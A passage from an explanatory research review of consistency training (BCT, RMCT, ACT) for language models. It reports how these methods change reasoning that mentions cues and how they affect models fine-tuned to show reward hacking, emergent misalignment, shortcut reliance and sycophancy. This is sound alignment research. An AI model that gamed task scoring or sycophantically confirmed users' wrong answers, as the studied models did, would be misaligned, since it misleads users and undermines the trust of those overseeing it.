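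They then checked how often the reasoning mentioned the cue on questions where the cue appeared to have changed the answer. BCT substantially reduced this rate for both models, on the trained cue and on average across the others. RMCT mostly preserved the rate, but lowered it for GPT-OSS on the trained cue.

This rate can fall without the model becoming less open about the cue. The questions were very hard and the responses were randomly sampled, so some answers would have changed even without the cue. Suppose the cue causes 30 changes and the model mentions it in 80% of them, while chance causes another 10 with no mentions. The overall rate is 60%. If training cuts the changes caused by the cue to 10, the rate falls to 40%, even though the model still mentions the cue in 80% of those changes. This effect cannot easily explain the GPT-OSS result on untrained cues, where mentions fell although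 BCT did not reduce the number of changed answers.

RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but many more responses. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions with 256 responses each, or 16,384 responses in all. BCT needed at least 2,000 training examples to have a significant effect.

### Models that already have a fault

Africa and Mani asked what consistency training does to a model that already misbehaves. They fine-tuned models to have one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods. The faults were:

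- reward hacking, or exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing it properly
- emergent misalignment, induced with risky financial advice
- reliance on a shortcut, in this case treating restaurant reviews that mention ambience as positive
- sycophancy, tested by whether the model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

The table shows the average rate of each fault before consistency training and the average change in percentage points. In plain self-training, a control, the model wrote its most likely answer to each prompt and was then trained on that answer.

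| Fault | Rate before | BCT | Runs in which BCT reduced the fault | ACT | Plain self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −48.5 | 19 of 20 | −55.2 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.5 | 19 of 20 | −17.2 | −0.8 |
| Shortcut | 40.3% | −13.2 | 14 of 20 | +9.5 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +10.0 | 7 of 20 | +18.8 | −0.7 |

The first two BCT results are statistically significant, but the rise in sycophancy is not. The evidence that consistency training strengthens sycophancy comes mainly from ACT, which reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs, and from the methods that train on selected or revised answers.

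This version of BCT differs from the original. According to the appendix, it does not train on a sampled answer but matches the model's output probabilities on the two prompts:

L = − Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | clean, t) log p(v | cued, t)

where v runs over every possible token and t over the positions where the two prompts line up. If the clean prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, each training step uses both figures, whereas ordinary BCT would use one sampled word. The best solution for that token is the same on average. But the clean probabilities apparently came from the model during training and not from a saved copy, so nothing kept the targets from drifting.

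The models may also have been so badly damaged that they could no longer do the tasks well enough to exploit the scoring. After BCT, they averaged 25.7% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, compared with about 52% for the methods that train on written answers. Damage explains the emergent misalignment results less well, because that test discarded incoherent answers. The MMLU scores are also uncertain, because the 482 runs of the other methods average 52% when grouped by method but 33% when grouped by model, and both cannot be right.

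### Brittle and stable faults

Africa and Mani suggest that training for agreement tends to remove brittle faults, because they appear only in some samples or under some prompts, and reinforces stable faults, because they appear nearly everywhere.

For example, if three answers are put to a vote and each has a 20% chance of containing the fault, the majority contains it 10% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, the majority contains it 97% of the time.

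Reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same rate but moved in opposite directions, so the average rate of a fault cannot decide the outcome. Africa and Mani instead compared the answers of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is indirect evidence, since a difference between two models does not show how one model's behaviour varies across prompts.

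In a small test with 70-billion-parameter models, the methods that train on written answers increased reward hacking in all ten runs. Larger models may exploit scoring more coherently, which would make reward hacking stable. But unless stability is measured in advance, this explanation can fit almost any result.

Plain self-training serves as a control because it trains a model on its own answers without enforcing agreement. It slightly reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, and had almost no average effect on sycophancy. Four of the five methods that select or revise answers raised sycophancy by 4 to 8 points. This suggests that selection and revision caused the increase, but only one of those methods differed significantly from plain self-training. BCT reduced reward hacking by 34 points more than the control did, so self-training alone does not explain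 that result.

The effect on sycophancy also depended heavily on the starting model. With the methods that train on written answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. Africa and Mani did not report this comparison for BCT. Most of the earlier stability experiments started from instruction-tuned models, for which the risk of strengthening sycophancy may be smaller.

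These results need not conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, who found that BCT made models more resistant to wrong suggestions. Their models mostly answered clean prompts well, so BCT reinforced good behaviour. Africa and Mani say that their sycophantic models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so the training targets were too. But the clean prompt in their example is a direct maths question, with no opinion to agree with. Sycophancy could still carry over as a habit of praise and validation, which they observed in sycophantic answers, but they did not report how often answers to clean prompts contained it.

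### What applies to rephrased prompts

The loss of helpful cues becomes a problem if a "rephrasing" adds or removes information, such as a user's reason for doubting an answer. A model trained on true rephrasings loses nothing by ignoring the differences between them.

The position result may matter more. Consistency training worked for new wordings of a suggestion but often failed when the suggestion appeared in a different position. Training on reworded instructions that always come before a passage might likewise fail when the instruction comes after it, so it makes sense to vary the position too.

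Whenever the targets come from the model itself, training can make its errors consistent across wordings. Suppose a model answers one question correctly under seven of ten wordings and another under three. Training each question on its majority answer could make the first correct under all ten wordings and the second under none. Accuracy would stay at 50%, and per-example variance would fall from 0.21 to zero. Measuring variance only on solvable questions would hide the damage, because the second question would no longer count as solvable.

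A majority vote may not improve the targets either. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen 3 1.7B's majority answer on TruthfulQA was no more accurate than its answer to the original wording.

Of the methods Africa and Mani tested, multi-view consistency is the closest to training on rephrasings. The model answers each prompt in three formats, and its ordinary answer becomes a training target only if it agrees with at least one of the other two. Training on these targets raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, significantly more than plain self-training. Requiring agreement can filter out unstable answers, but not errors that appear in every format. Correct labels from a dataset avoid this problem because they contradict the model's stable errors.

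Rate matching could also work without a clean prompt. Imran and colleagues note that the target could be the average rate across all the prompts in a set, which would suit rephrasings because no wording has to serve as the standard. They did not test this. If a model is right 60% of the time under one wording and 20% under another, matching both to the average would make it right 40% of the time under each. Two independently sampled answers would still differ in correctness 48% of the time, so users would not get the same answer each time they asked.
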